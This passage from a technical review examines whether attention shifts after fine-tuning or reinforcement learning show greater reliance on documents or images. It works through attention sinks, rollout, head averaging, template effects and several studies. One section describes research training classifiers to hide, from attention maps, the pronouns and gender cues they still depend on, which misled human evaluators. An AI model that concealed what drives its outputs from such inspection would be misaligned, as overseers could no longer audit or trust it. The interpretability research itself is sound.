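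The same constraint can raise attention to a document when nothing about the document's own matching score has changed. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink, 0.1 to the document and 0.1 to the question. If training lowers the sink's score by about 1, the sink's weight falls to 0.6 and the other two double to 0.2. The total for the document has risen by 100%, but the head has not learned to favour documents. Taking the ratio of two weights from the same head exposes this, because the softmax denominator cancels:

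$$\log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j - q_i \cdot k_m}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In the example, the ratio of document to question is 1 before and after.

Unlike attention to an empty sink, this extra attention may have an effect. If the value vectors are unchanged, the head now copies twice as much from the document, and the model could well rely more on both the document and the question. It would be wrong to conclude from this that training had taught the model something specific about documents. The model's reliance on the document may also not rise at all, for instance if the tokens that lost attention were already carrying the document's content.

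### Information that has already moved

After the first layer, each token's vector contains information from other tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the token at that position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor in 30% of cases. A simple linear map could still identify 93% of tokens from their final vectors, so a vector keeps some information about its own token even though most of its content comes from others.

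A model can use a document indirectly, through the question. In an early layer, the question's tokens pick up the relevant fact from the document, and in a later layer the answer token attends to the question. The answer token may attend little to the document itself, although the answer depends on it. If training makes the answer token attend to the document directly, the measured attention will rise sharply, even though the same fact reaches the answer as before.

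Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to account for these indirect routes. It averages the heads in each layer to get an attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, mixes that equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the part of each vector that stays where it is, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde{A} = B^{(L)} B^{(L-1)} \cdots B^{(1)}, \qquad B^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

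Direct attention to a document can nearly double while the document's share under attention rollout, which also counts indirect routes, stays the same. In an invented two-layer model, a question token gives the document 0.6 of its attention in the first layer, where the answer token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer token gives 0.1 to the document and 0.6 to the question. Rollout halves these weights to account for residual connections, then multiplies them along each route. The document's share is 0.05 directly and 0.09 through the question, for a total of 0.14. If training changes the second-layer weights to 0.19 on the document and 0.3 on the question, the direct route rises to 0.095 and the route through the question falls to 0.045, so the total is still 0.14.

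To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and compared the effect with the attention the word had received. The rank correlation for raw attention was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in the middle layers, and 0.29 in the last. The correlation for rollout rose steadily to 0.71 in the last layer. Rollout's advantage nearly vanished in a larger model fine-tuned on film reviews, where the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

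Rollout ignores value vectors and feed-forward networks, so it cannot detect versions A to C. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states develop. Rollout is also poorly suited to current language models. Abnar and Zuidema warn that when a model can't attend to later tokens, rollout favours the beginning of the text, where supplied documents often are. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a text-generating model and used it to find the relevant words in a passage. Its average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and observes the effect on the output.

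Brunner and colleagues also proved that part of an attention shift can have no effect whatsoever. Each head's value vectors have a fixed number of entries, $d_v$, which is 64 in BERT. If the text has $n$ tokens and $n$ is larger than $d_v + 1$, there are at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent directions in which the weights could move, while staying positive and summing to 1, without changing the head's output. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is at least 935. The proof holds the value vectors fixed and doesn't show that training tends to move weights in those directions. But the authors also removed the ineffective part of BERT's attention, and the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared with it.

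### Cancellation between heads

When a head adds more of a source's content to the running vector, another component can subtract it. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Some heads attend to where that name appears earlier in the sentence and raise its logit, while others, called negative name movers, attend to it and lower its logit.

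Fine-tuning strengthened both kinds. The helpful heads won, and the recipient's lead over the other name grew from 6.32 logits after one pass through the training data to 11.56 after three. But a researcher who added up attention to the recipient's name would have counted the opposing heads as if they were working together. With a slightly different balance, attention could have risen everywhere without changing the answer. (Heads can also compensate for one another when researchers remove one, which complicates ablation.)

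### Averaging over heads

Most heads contribute little to any given answer, so an average over all of them mostly reflects heads that don't matter. Suppose a layer has 24 heads and only two carry information from the document to the answer. Training lowers those two heads' attention to the document from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises it in the other 22 from 0.10 to 0.15. The average rises from 0.13 to 0.17, even though both heads that matter attend to the document less.

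Kadem and Zheng describe evidence from BERT that this can happen. Most of its 144 heads mattered little when researchers removed them one at a time, and the heads with the highest average attention were not necessarily the important ones. Kang and colleagues also found differences between heads when they moved attention from sinks to the rest of the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Doing this only in heads that already focused on informative parts of the image improved accuracy on one set of visual questions from 62.0% to 63.5%. Doing it in every head left the model unable to answer, so it scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.

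Averaging attention across layers can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), attention associated with rare words generally rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in layers 20 to 32 after fine-tuning.

The layers whose attention changes most are also not necessarily the ones that matter most for a task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after fine-tuning and estimated which components mattered for each task. The layers with the most important components were largely not those where attention had changed most. However, the study averaged attention changes over the heads in each layer, so it could have missed a large change in one important head.

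### Differences in text, template and token count

All of this can happen when both checkpoints read exactly the same tokens. Often they don't, and then attention can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with how training changed the model's processing of the source. Researchers have two common corrections. Teacher forcing feeds both models the same fixed text, so neither reads its own writing. Per-token normalisation divides the attention that a source receives by what it would get if attention were spread evenly:

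$$E = \frac{a_s}{n_s / n}$$

Here $a_s$ is the attention from one position to the source, $n_s$ is the number of tokens in the source, and $n$ is the number of tokens the position can attend to. An $E$ of 1 means the source gets attention in proportion to its number of tokens.

| Difference between the two measurements | Does teacher forcing remove it? | Does per-token normalisation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
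| Wording of the response | Yes | No |
| Length of the response | Yes | Partly |
| Chat template | Only if the fixed text includes the template | No |
| Number of tokens in the source | Only if both models receive identical tokens | Partly |

Attention to a source can change because the model's wording changes. For example, if tokens that quote a document give it 0.5 of their attention and all other tokens give it 0.1, then fine-tuning that raises the share of quoting tokens from 20% to 50% will raise average attention to the document from 0.18 to 0.30, even if the model processes each kind of token as it did before. Teacher forcing removes this difference by running both checkpoints on the same fixed text. It also removes a change in behaviour that may be interesting, since a model that quotes more may well be using its documents more. An answer written by one checkpoint may be unusual for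 the other, so a shift is more convincing if it appears on answers from both.

Longer responses reduce the share of attention that goes to the source. If attention is spread evenly across all tokens, a 500-token document in a prompt with 100 other tokens gets a share of 0.83 at the start of the response and 0.50 after 400 response tokens. $E$ is 1 at both points, so normalisation works in this idealised case. Real attention is uneven, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that its measure of attention to the first token tends to fall as texts get longer. That leaves more attention for other tokens, and $E$ does not correct for this.

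The chat template is the fixed wording and special markers that surround each message. Researchers often give a chat model its template but give the original model plain text, and this difference alone can change attention. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model in which a beginning marker always came first, then tested it with and without the marker. The share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3 fell from 90.84% with the marker to 0.05% without it. The model's predictions also became much worse, although its parameters were the same in both tests. Teacher forcing won't help if it fixes only the response and leaves each model with its own format. It is better to run both checkpoints in both formats and compare them within each one.

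A source's token count can change if researchers use a different image resolution, retrieve more passages or change the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a document grows from 500 of 1,000 tokens to 750 of 1,250, a model that spreads its attention evenly will increase the document's share from 0.5 to 0.6, and $E$ correctly stays at 1. The correction fails when the source contains a sink. If most of the attention to a system prompt goes to its first token, doubling the prompt's length barely changes the attention it receives, so $E$ falls by almost half. Researchers should therefore exclude sinks before normalising or, better, give both checkpoints the same tokens.

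## What have attention shifts reported after training shown?

Researchers who report an attention shift after training usually also say what they think the model learned. For example, *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), which evaluates the context-informed grounding method mentioned earlier, found that models fine-tuned with relevant text more often attended most strongly to that text. The paper interprets this as a "mechanistic shift" in how the models reach a decision.

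Four other studies also tested behaviour or intervened on the model, so readers can check how much their evidence shows. Three reported that attention had shifted, and one found a large improvement in behaviour with almost no shift. None of the four rewarded the model for its attention, a practice the next section covers.

### Attention to images in three training recipes

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined three published recipes for training vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. All three start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and apply supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. For each layer, they averaged the attention that reasoning tokens (the steps a model writes before its answer) gave to image tokens. In all three recipes, the middle and later layers had a higher average after reinforcement learning than after supervised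 fine-tuning, while the average in the early layers was about the same.

The pattern appeared in three separately trained models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, each model processed its own reasoning instead of a fixed text, so differences in wording or length could account for part of the rise.

Li and colleagues also scored the models' answers in three ways. A question counted towards the image score if the model answered correctly with the real image and wrongly with a black one. It counted towards the description score if the model answered correctly both with the real image and with a black image accompanied by a written description of the original. The text score was accuracy on mathematics problems without images. The table gives each score, in per cent, for the starting model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after reinforcement learning.

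| Recipe | Image score | Description score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38 → 47 → 42 | 46 → 55 → 61 | 63 → 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 38 → 44 → 50 | 46 → 46 → 54 | 63 → 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 38 → 40 → 35 | 46 → 56 → 59 | 63 → 81 → 88 |

The image score comes closest of the three to measuring reliance, since it compares answers with and without the image's content. Reinforcement learning raised it by 6 points in MMR1 and lowered it by 5 in each of the other two recipes, although attention to the image rose in all three. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the changes may be due to chance. A black image is also a crude replacement, and an ordinary image with a different correct answer would be better. Even so, these results don't suggest a consistent increase in reliance on images.

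The description score did rise in every recipe, and Li and colleagues take this as better alignment between vision and reasoning. But the score would also count questions that the model could answer from their wording alone, so it can rise because the model has become better at mathematics, with no change in how it uses images.

The researchers built hybrid models to locate what reinforcement learning had changed. They divided the 28 layers into early, middle and late blocks and copied blocks from the reinforcement-trained model into the supervised one. Copying the middle and late blocks raised the description score by 3 to 5 points and the text score by 1 to 4. Of the six hybrids, only this one improved both scores in every recipe, which is some evidence that the useful changes were in those layers.

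The evidence is not very specific, though, because three of the other hybrids also raised the description score in every recipe. In MMR1, copying only the early block raised the text score from 60 to 79, while the full reinforcement-trained model scored 62, so a hybrid can evidently do things that neither of its parent models does. The image score of the middle-and-late hybrid fell by 5 and 7 points in two recipes and rose by 2 in the third.

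The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner with one block frozen at a time. They conclude that freezing the late block "eliminates improvements", but their figures are less clear. The description score was 21 before reinforcement learning, 29 after the ordinary version and 27 with the late block frozen, so three quarters of the gain survived. The text score reached 34 with or without the freeze. Freezing the middle block lowered the image score from 33 to 25, yet left the description score at 29. (The supervised model's text score is 26 in this test and 78 in the merging test, so figures from the two can't be compared.)

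Neither test isolates attention, because a block also contains feed-forward networks. The researchers didn't report the hybrids' attention weights. Swapping only the attention modules between checkpoints, as some studies in a later section do, would be more informative.

Another of their experiments makes the attention shift harder to interpret. In the starting model, they took pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and swapped the image tokens' vectors at one layer at a time. The swaps changed the model's answers mainly when made in the early and middle layers. Attention rose mainly in the middle and later layers, so part of the rise was probably in layers where the image's content had little effect on the answer before training. Reinforcement learning may have changed that, but they didn't repeat the swaps on the trained models.

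This study supports the first of the three claims set out earlier, that attention to the source changed, but with some doubt because the text was not held fixed. Its most relevant score for reliance rose in one recipe and fell in two. The study did not test whether the attention shift caused any change in behaviour.

### A small shift and a larger intervention

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, come closer to testing the causal claim. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning in four simulated environments. In one, FrozenLake, the model sees a picture of a grid and has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Its success rate there rose from 15.62% to 78.13%.

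That improvement could have come from better planning alone, so the researchers also asked the model simple questions about pictures from each environment, such as how many holes a map contained. Accuracy on these questions improved in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions did not improve this accuracy.

These questions are better evidence about reliance than most accuracy tests because the wording is the same for every FrozenLake picture and the nine possible answers are equally common. A model that ignored the picture would be right about 11% of the time, so higher accuracy means that the answers track the picture more closely. This is still not quite an increase in reliance as defined earlier, because the untrained model's answers might have varied just as much from picture to picture but been wrong more often.

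Zhang and colleagues measured attention with relative attention per token (RAPT), a metric from *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). RAPT is the same quantity as $E$ in the previous section. An image with a RAPT of 0.6 receives 60% as much attention per token as the whole input.

The study that introduced RAPT is itself a warning against treating attention as use. In several families of vision-language models, Liu and colleagues found that deeper layers gave more attention to the part of an image that contained the answer than to other parts, even when the model answered wrongly. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the evidence, since it may have used the evidence badly. But attention to the right place was clearly not enough. (A later section describes a robot whose attention follows an object while its arm does not.)

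In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the RAPT of image tokens rose from 0.3397 before reinforcement learning to 0.3578 after it, and that of text tokens fell from 2.6979 to 2.6600. It is possible to convert these figures into approximate shares of attention. If image tokens make up a fraction $p$ of the input and text tokens the rest, the average over all tokens has to be 1:

$$0.3397\,p + 2.6979\,(1 - p) = 1$$

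This gives $p \approx 0.72$, so the image's share of attention was about 0.72 × 0.3397, or 24.5%, before training and 25.8% afterwards. Training moved a little over 1% of all attention from text to image. The researchers acknowledge that this shift is small, but it went in the same direction across environments, and they argue that it contributed to the gain in accuracy.

To test this, they gave the untrained model extra attention to the image. They added a constant $\lambda$ to the matching score of every image token, before the softmax, in the second half of the layers. If a head gives the image a share $a$ of its attention, the share becomes

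$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\lambda}}{a\,e^{\lambda} + 1 - a}$$

Accuracy on the FrozenLake questions rose from 28.89% to 33.89% (from 52 to 61 correct answers out of 180). It rose less elsewhere, from 82.22% to 83.33% in EzPoints (a card game), from 25.00% to 27.86% in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and from 78.75% to 80.50% in Navigation (a simulated house). When the bias was added to text tokens instead, FrozenLake accuracy fell to 23.33%, so arbitrary disturbance of the model does not explain the improvement.

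This is good evidence that the untrained model gave its images too little attention for these questions. It does not show that reinforcement learning improved the model by correcting that, because training could have raised accuracy in another way. In a different model, Qwen3-VL-4B, a bias fitted to similar questions raised FrozenLake accuracy from 42.22% to 53.33%, slightly more than the 51.89% that reinforcement learning achieved. That result is also weak evidence of how training produced its gain.

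The added bias was also much stronger than the shift it was meant to imitate. The smallest non-zero $\lambda$ the researchers considered was 0.25. By the formula above, this would raise an image share from 24.5% to 29.4%, almost four times the change from training. (Only half the layers received the bias, so the average change over all layers would be about twice the change from training.) A $\lambda$ of about 0.07 would have matched the training shift. These figures are rough because they assume that all heads have the same attention.

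Zhang and colleagues directly measured how a bias they fitted by training affected attention. In Sokoban, it raised the image's RAPT from 0.411 to 0.632, an increase of 0.221, which is about 12 times the 0.0181 increase from reinforcement learning. The starting points differ, so the comparison is inexact, but measured in shares of attention, the fitted bias still produced a shift about seven times as large. Nobody has shown that a shift as small as the one from reinforcement learning would noticeably affect accuracy.

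Some evidence also suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than extra attention. Adding the fixed bias to reinforcement-trained checkpoints in FrozenLake still raised accuracy by 3.9 to 7.8 points, similar to the 5 points it had added to the untrained model. If reinforcement learning had already supplied the benefit of extra attention, the bias would probably have added less.

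The other sign comes from probes, small classifiers used to predict the correct answer from a model's internal vectors. In FrozenLake, reinforcement learning raised probe accuracy from 80.56% to 91.67% at layer 17, the last layer in the first half of the model, and from 80.56% to 85.56% at the final layer. So the vectors already contained more usable information before the layers where the researchers added the bias. According to the paper, training also shifted attention most in those deeper layers.

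The study did not test whether the accuracy gain survives when the shift is removed from the trained model. Researchers could subtract a small bias from the attention scores of its image tokens until the image received the same attention as before training, and repeat the questions. If most of the gain disappeared, that would be good evidence that it depended on the shift. If accuracy barely changed, the gain must have come mainly from something else training altered, such as the value vectors or the feed-forward networks. Without this test, the study establishes a small attention shift and better use of images, but not that the shift caused the improvement.

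### Instruction tuning and the chat template

An older study, *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), reported a shift in the opposite direction, away from what the user supplies. The researchers hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text, asked models to retrieve it, and measured recall, the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the answer. Across eight open models, most instruction-tuned versions did worse than the original pretrained ones when the prompt used the chat template.

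The tuned models recovered much of the loss when the template was removed. Recall rose from 0.9207 to 0.9578 in Llama-2-13B-Chat, and from 0.8471 to 0.9932 in a model with a longer context window. The tuned models could therefore still retrieve the sentence, and Wang and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning had taught them to give less weight to text that the template marks as the user's.

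They looked for this bias in the attention weights by comparing each tuned model with and without the template, not before and after training. A template alone can change attention, so to attribute a shift to training, they would also have had to show that the template lowered attention to the user's text more in the tuned models than in the pretrained ones.

The choice of attention head also makes a measured fall in attention more likely. For each prompt, the paper selected the head in layer 15 that gave the user's text the most attention without the template, then measured the same head with it. Suppose a layer has two heads, each of which randomly gives the user's text either 0.5 or 0.7 of its attention, with or without the template. The chosen head averages 0.65 without the template, because it is the higher of the two, and 0.6 with it. Attention appears to fall by 0.05 although the template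 has no effect. Choosing the head on one set of prompts and measuring it on another would avoid this.

The totals are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues left out the template's own tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, but kept the special token at the beginning of the text. That token is often an attention sink, so the user's share could fall simply because that token's share rose.

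Attention to the user's text fell in every model, but Llama 3 and Gemma 2 still retrieved the sentence perfectly at the lengths tested.

The researchers then tried to reverse the shift. In one head per layer, they multiplied the weights on everything except the user's text by a number below 1 and rescaled the weights. They tested this on the retrieval task and on two sets of questions about passages, QuAC and DROP. QuAC mostly requires finding the right sentence, while DROP also requires operations such as counting or addition. All the figures in the table are for prompts with the template.

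| Task | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With steering | Llama-2-13B-Chat | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence retrieval (recall) | 0.9917 | 0.9935 | 0.9207 | 0.9375 |
| QuAC (score out of 100) | 22.20 | 22.20 | 18.60 | 19.00 |
| DROP (score out of 100) | 44.22 | 44.16 | 46.20 | 45.84 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering recovered about 45% of the recall lost to the template. This is closer to the test missing from the study by Zhang and colleagues, because it counters the attention shift in the affected model. The recovery is some evidence that attention contributed to the loss, although the loss came from using the template and not directly from training.

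Wang and colleagues tried six multipliers from 0.01 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best retrieval recall. The evidence would be better if the steering had restored attention to its level without the template. If the user's text has half of a head's attention, a multiplier of 0.1 raises its share to 91%, which could be far more than the template took away. DROP scores fell slightly in both models, so extra attention to a passage did not help with every task that depended on the passage. The researchers also write that attention "may not fully explain" the bias.

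The researchers still found attention useful for picking out training examples that seemed to depend on the user's text. They added a special token to those examples before fine-tuning. With the same token in the test prompts, scores on SQuAD, another set of questions about passages, rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and training data. They didn't compare this with marking random examples, so it isn't clear how much the attention measure contributed.

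More recent behavioural evidence, which doesn't rely on attention, partly supports their conclusion. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) measured how often models agree with a statement in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. Pretrained models generally agreed at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. But the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B agreed 18.1% more than its pretrained version, so instruction tuning doesn't always reduce reliance on the prompt.

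Comparisons between released models can't show which part of training was responsible, because their developers changed many things at once. In a more controlled experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues supplied eight documents with every training question and varied only how many (none, four or all eight) came from the question's subject. Models trained with more documents from that subject did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, and worse when the documents were misleading or absent. Since every model trained with the same number of documents, the difference probably came from the documents' relevance rather than the extra text.

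### Better image revision with almost the same attention

If attention weights can differ from what a model uses, training should sometimes change the model's behaviour a great deal while leaving its attention unchanged. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with BAGEL, a model that can interpret and generate images. It produces an image from a request, examines the result, writes down what is wrong and how to fix it, and then generates a revised image, for up to three rounds.

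Supervised fine-tuning taught the model this procedure, but the model repaired only 20.59% of the images it first got wrong. Reinforcement learning raised this to 64.94%. Its first images stayed about as accurate, so nearly all the improvement came from the revisions.

Fan and colleagues replayed ten sequences of revisions through the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. They mapped how much attention the model's written comments gave to each part of the images, averaged over all 28 layers. BAGEL represents an image with two sets of tokens, one for interpreting it and one for generating it. The maps from the two checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.98 for the generation tokens and above 0.99 for the interpretation tokens. Both checkpoints also divided attention between the current image and earlier ones in much the same way. In the third round, 48% of the diagnosis's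 attention to images went to the current image before reinforcement learning, and 45% did afterward.

These results show only that attention stayed the same on a fairly coarse scale. A correlation would not change if the trained model doubled its attention to every image token, and averaging over layers can hide changes in opposite directions. The researchers report that images received 10% to 13% of all attention, which rules out a doubling. But a rise from 10% to 13% would be more than twice the shift that Zhang and colleagues found and considered important. Ten sequences are also a small sample.

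A separate experiment shows more directly what had changed. The researchers took 154 incorrect images and changed only the editing instruction, not the image, the image generator or its random noise. Instructions from the supervised model repaired 21.4% of the images, about the same as repeating the original request (20.5%), while those from the reinforcement-trained model repaired 48.4%. Instructions written by a fixed rule to spell out every requirement repaired 27.6%, so the reinforcement-trained model wasn't succeeding just by being more explicit.

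Much of the improvement therefore came from the model's written comments, while its attention to the image stayed nearly the same. Training the two abilities separately gave a similar result. Reinforcement learning on the written comments alone brought the repair rate to 49.4%, and on image generation alone to 22.8%. Someone looking only at the attention maps would have missed most of this improvement.

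It is unclear whether the model now relied more on the image. Its instructions may have improved because it made better use of what it saw, or because it learned which kinds of instruction the image generator follows well. In the second case, the image might matter no more than before. Fan and colleagues didn't test this by replacing the image. They could have shown the model a different failed image for the same request, then applied the instruction it wrote to the original image. If the wrong image reduced the repair rate much more after reinforcement learning than before, the model's reliance on the image would have increased with almost no change in attention.

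## Does attention still track use when training rewards attention?

In ordinary fine-tuning, the objective does not mention attention. If a head starts to attend more to a document, one likely reason is that copying from the document made the correct answer more probable, so the shift is some evidence of use. That changes when researchers put attention into the objective. Suppose training minimises

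$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda A$$

where $A$ is the attention that one layer gives to the document and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The model can now lower its loss by raising $A$, whether or not the heads copy anything useful. The extra term doesn't even act on what those heads copy. $A$ depends on their query and key matrices, and its gradient with respect to their value and output matrices is zero.

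Rewarding attention during training is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. A rise in the rewarded attention shows only that the optimisation worked, not that the model makes more use of what it attends to.

### Hiding the words a model depends on

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained text classifiers to put little attention on words they needed. They chose a set of words for each task and added a penalty to the usual loss:

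$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - s)$$

Here $s$ is the total attention on the chosen words. The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ if they receive half of the attention and $0.01\lambda$ if they receive 1%.

In the clearest of their tasks, the model had to say whether a biography was about a man or a woman, and the researchers had assigned the correct answers from the pronouns alone. A BiLSTM trained without the pronouns was right 63.3% of the time. One trained with the pronouns was right every time and gave them 96.8% of its attention. Training with the penalty cut that attention to almost nothing, but accuracy stayed at 100%. The model could hardly have reached that accuracy without the pronouns, so the accuracy is good evidence, independent of attention, that it still relied on them. BERT's average attention to the pronouns also fell, from 80.8% to below 0.001%, while its accuracy fell only from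 100% to 99.9%.

To find out how the models did this, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because information about the pronouns had already reached the hidden states of neighbouring words. A simpler model, which attended directly to separate word vectors, dropped to about 50%. It had still been using its tiny weights on the pronouns, which training had offset by making the pronouns' vectors much longer. Both mechanisms also occur in ordinary models, as the previous sections described, but here the penalty favoured them during training.

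The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy. In another task, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review itself. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed above 90%. Smaller models may lack the capacity to get information from the review without the penalised attention.

The penalised model's attention maps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at maps from models trained to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, using data in which gender strongly predicted the profession. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although both models used gender and were about 96% accurate. They rated the misleading maps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

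### Raising an attention measure to its ceiling

He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tried the reverse by rewarding a sign of use. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. Each prompt had two versions, one with four correctly labelled examples and one with the labels shuffled. The difference in accuracy between the two roughly measures how much the model relies on the examples.

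Their attention measure compares the last token's attention weights under the two versions, $p$ and $q$. It is the distance $\|p - q\|$, averaged over all heads in layers 8 to 16. It has a ceiling because

$$\|p - q\|^2 = \|p\|^2 + \|q\|^2 - 2\,p \cdot q \le 2$$

Attention weights are never negative and sum to 1, so $\|p\|^2$ is at most 1 and $p \cdot q$ is at least 0. The distance reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414, only if a head puts all its attention on one token in the first version and all of it on a different token in the second. A head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens, and moves to two other tokens when the labels change, scores only 1. The measure therefore rewards both concentrated attention and attention that responds to the examples.

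The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 5,000 steps on ordinary instructions, adding a reward for this distance to the loss. On held-out prompts, the measure rose from 0.516 to 1.413. The gap in accuracy on question answering ended at −0.010. On 240 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 0.371 to 0.279, where guessing would give 0.25.

Before training, the most-attended token was an example's label 58% of the time. Afterwards, it was a label 26% of the time, a punctuation or formatting token 31% of the time, and another word from the examples 41% of the time. The average weight on this token rose from 0.18 to 0.94.

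At least one of these figures is wrong or comes from different data. A check on layers 12 to 20 gave a distance of 1.418, above the ceiling. Because $\|p\|^2$ can't exceed the largest weight in $p$, an average top weight of 0.94 also limits the average distance to $\sqrt{0.94 + 1}$, about 1.39, even if attention under the other version were perfectly concentrated. The measure evidently rose a great deal, but its exact final value is doubtful.

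### What the comparison models show

He and Hu present this as attention and behaviour diverging under optimisation, but the results from their comparison models support only part of that claim. They fine-tuned three other copies of Llama-2-7B on the same instructions without the attention reward, and tested every copy on a second task. Each prompt in that task gave two categories arbitrary labels, such as A and B, so the model could learn which label belonged to which category only from the examples.

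| Model | Attention measure | Accuracy gap, question answering | Accuracy gap, arbitrary labels | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.516 | not reported | 0.306 | 0.371 |
| Attention frozen | 0.492 | 0.025 | 0.302 | 0.338 |
| Feed-forward networks frozen | 0.482 | 0.005 | 0.275 | 0.342 |
| All parameters trained | 0.500 | 0.035 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| All parameters trained, attention rewarded | 1.413 | −0.010 | 0.352 | 0.279 |

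On question answering, the gap was near zero in every fine-tuned model, and the differences between models were smaller than the sampling error of about 0.046. None of these models made much use of the correct labels in this task, so the lack of a gap can't be attributed to the attention reward. An appendix to the paper acknowledges this.

On the task with arbitrary labels, the model trained with the attention reward had the largest gap (95% interval 0.292 to 0.413). The fairest comparison is with the model in which all the same parameters were trained without the reward. Its gap was 0.188 (95% interval 0.115 to 0.260), and the two intervals do not overlap. The reward may have preserved some of the reliance on the examples that ordinary fine-tuning reduced, but there was only one training run of each kind.

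The results support only a narrower claim, that a large rise in the rewarded attention measure came with little or no rise in reliance. The attention measure grew 2.7-fold, while the gap on arbitrary labels rose from 0.306 to 0.352, which is within sampling error. The results do not show that the model had stopped learning from examples, since it clearly still did so on the second task.

They also cast some doubt on the attention measure in models that were never rewarded for it. Ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters cut the gap on arbitrary labels by more than a third, but the measure barely changed, from 0.516 to 0.500. He and Hu recommend the measure as a diagnostic for models not trained on it, but here it would have failed to detect what was probably a real loss of reliance.

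The tokens that gained attention are also weaker evidence than they seem for He and Hu's conclusion that the model learned to attend to tokens with little information about the answer. A punctuation mark after a label may have picked up information about the label in an earlier layer, and the large gap on arbitrary labels shows that the model was getting that information somehow. Their theoretical argument is sounder. Each head could attend to one uninformative formatting token in the first version and a different one in the second. The model would then earn the maximum reward without using the examples at all, and the reward could not distinguish it from a model that used them well. This proves that the reward permits such a solution, but it doesn't show that Llama-2-7B learned it.

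The fall in MMLU accuracy is about 22 of 240 questions. A single run is weak evidence, because three runs in another part of the study that differed only in their random seed scored between 0.313 and 0.429. The fall is more believable because accuracy also fell in a related experiment, which scaled the attention reward by how much the correct examples raised the log-probability of the right answer. This was meant to reward attention only when it helped, but MMLU accuracy still fell to 0.283, the attention measure still reached 1.397, and the gap on question answering was 0.020. The researchers suggest that a stricter version might work better.

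### Gains from training attention directly

Four studies of vision-language models report better answers after training the models to attend more to relevant parts of an image. None measured how much replacing the image changed the model's answers before and after training, so none shows that training made the models rely more on the image. Two of the studies include other checks that don't depend on attention.

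Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, built a map of where the model should attend in each training image, such as the points where two lines cross. They added a loss for the KL divergence between this map and the attention from the last answer token. Before computing the loss, they rescaled the attention to the image to sum to 1, so the loss depends on where in the image the model attends, not on how much attention the image gets overall.

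With this loss, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted line crossings correctly in 70.2% of test images, compared with 62.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy at judging whether a line joined two points rose from 53.8% to 62.2%. On RefCOCO, an established test of finding the object a phrase describes, the gain was under one percentage point. Like the FrozenLake questions, the crossings task has fixed wording and equally common answers, so the higher accuracy there reflects information from the image. But the maps also gave the model the locations of the crossings during training, which ordinary fine-tuning did not. Giving the control model those locations in text form would help show whether the attention loss itself mattered.

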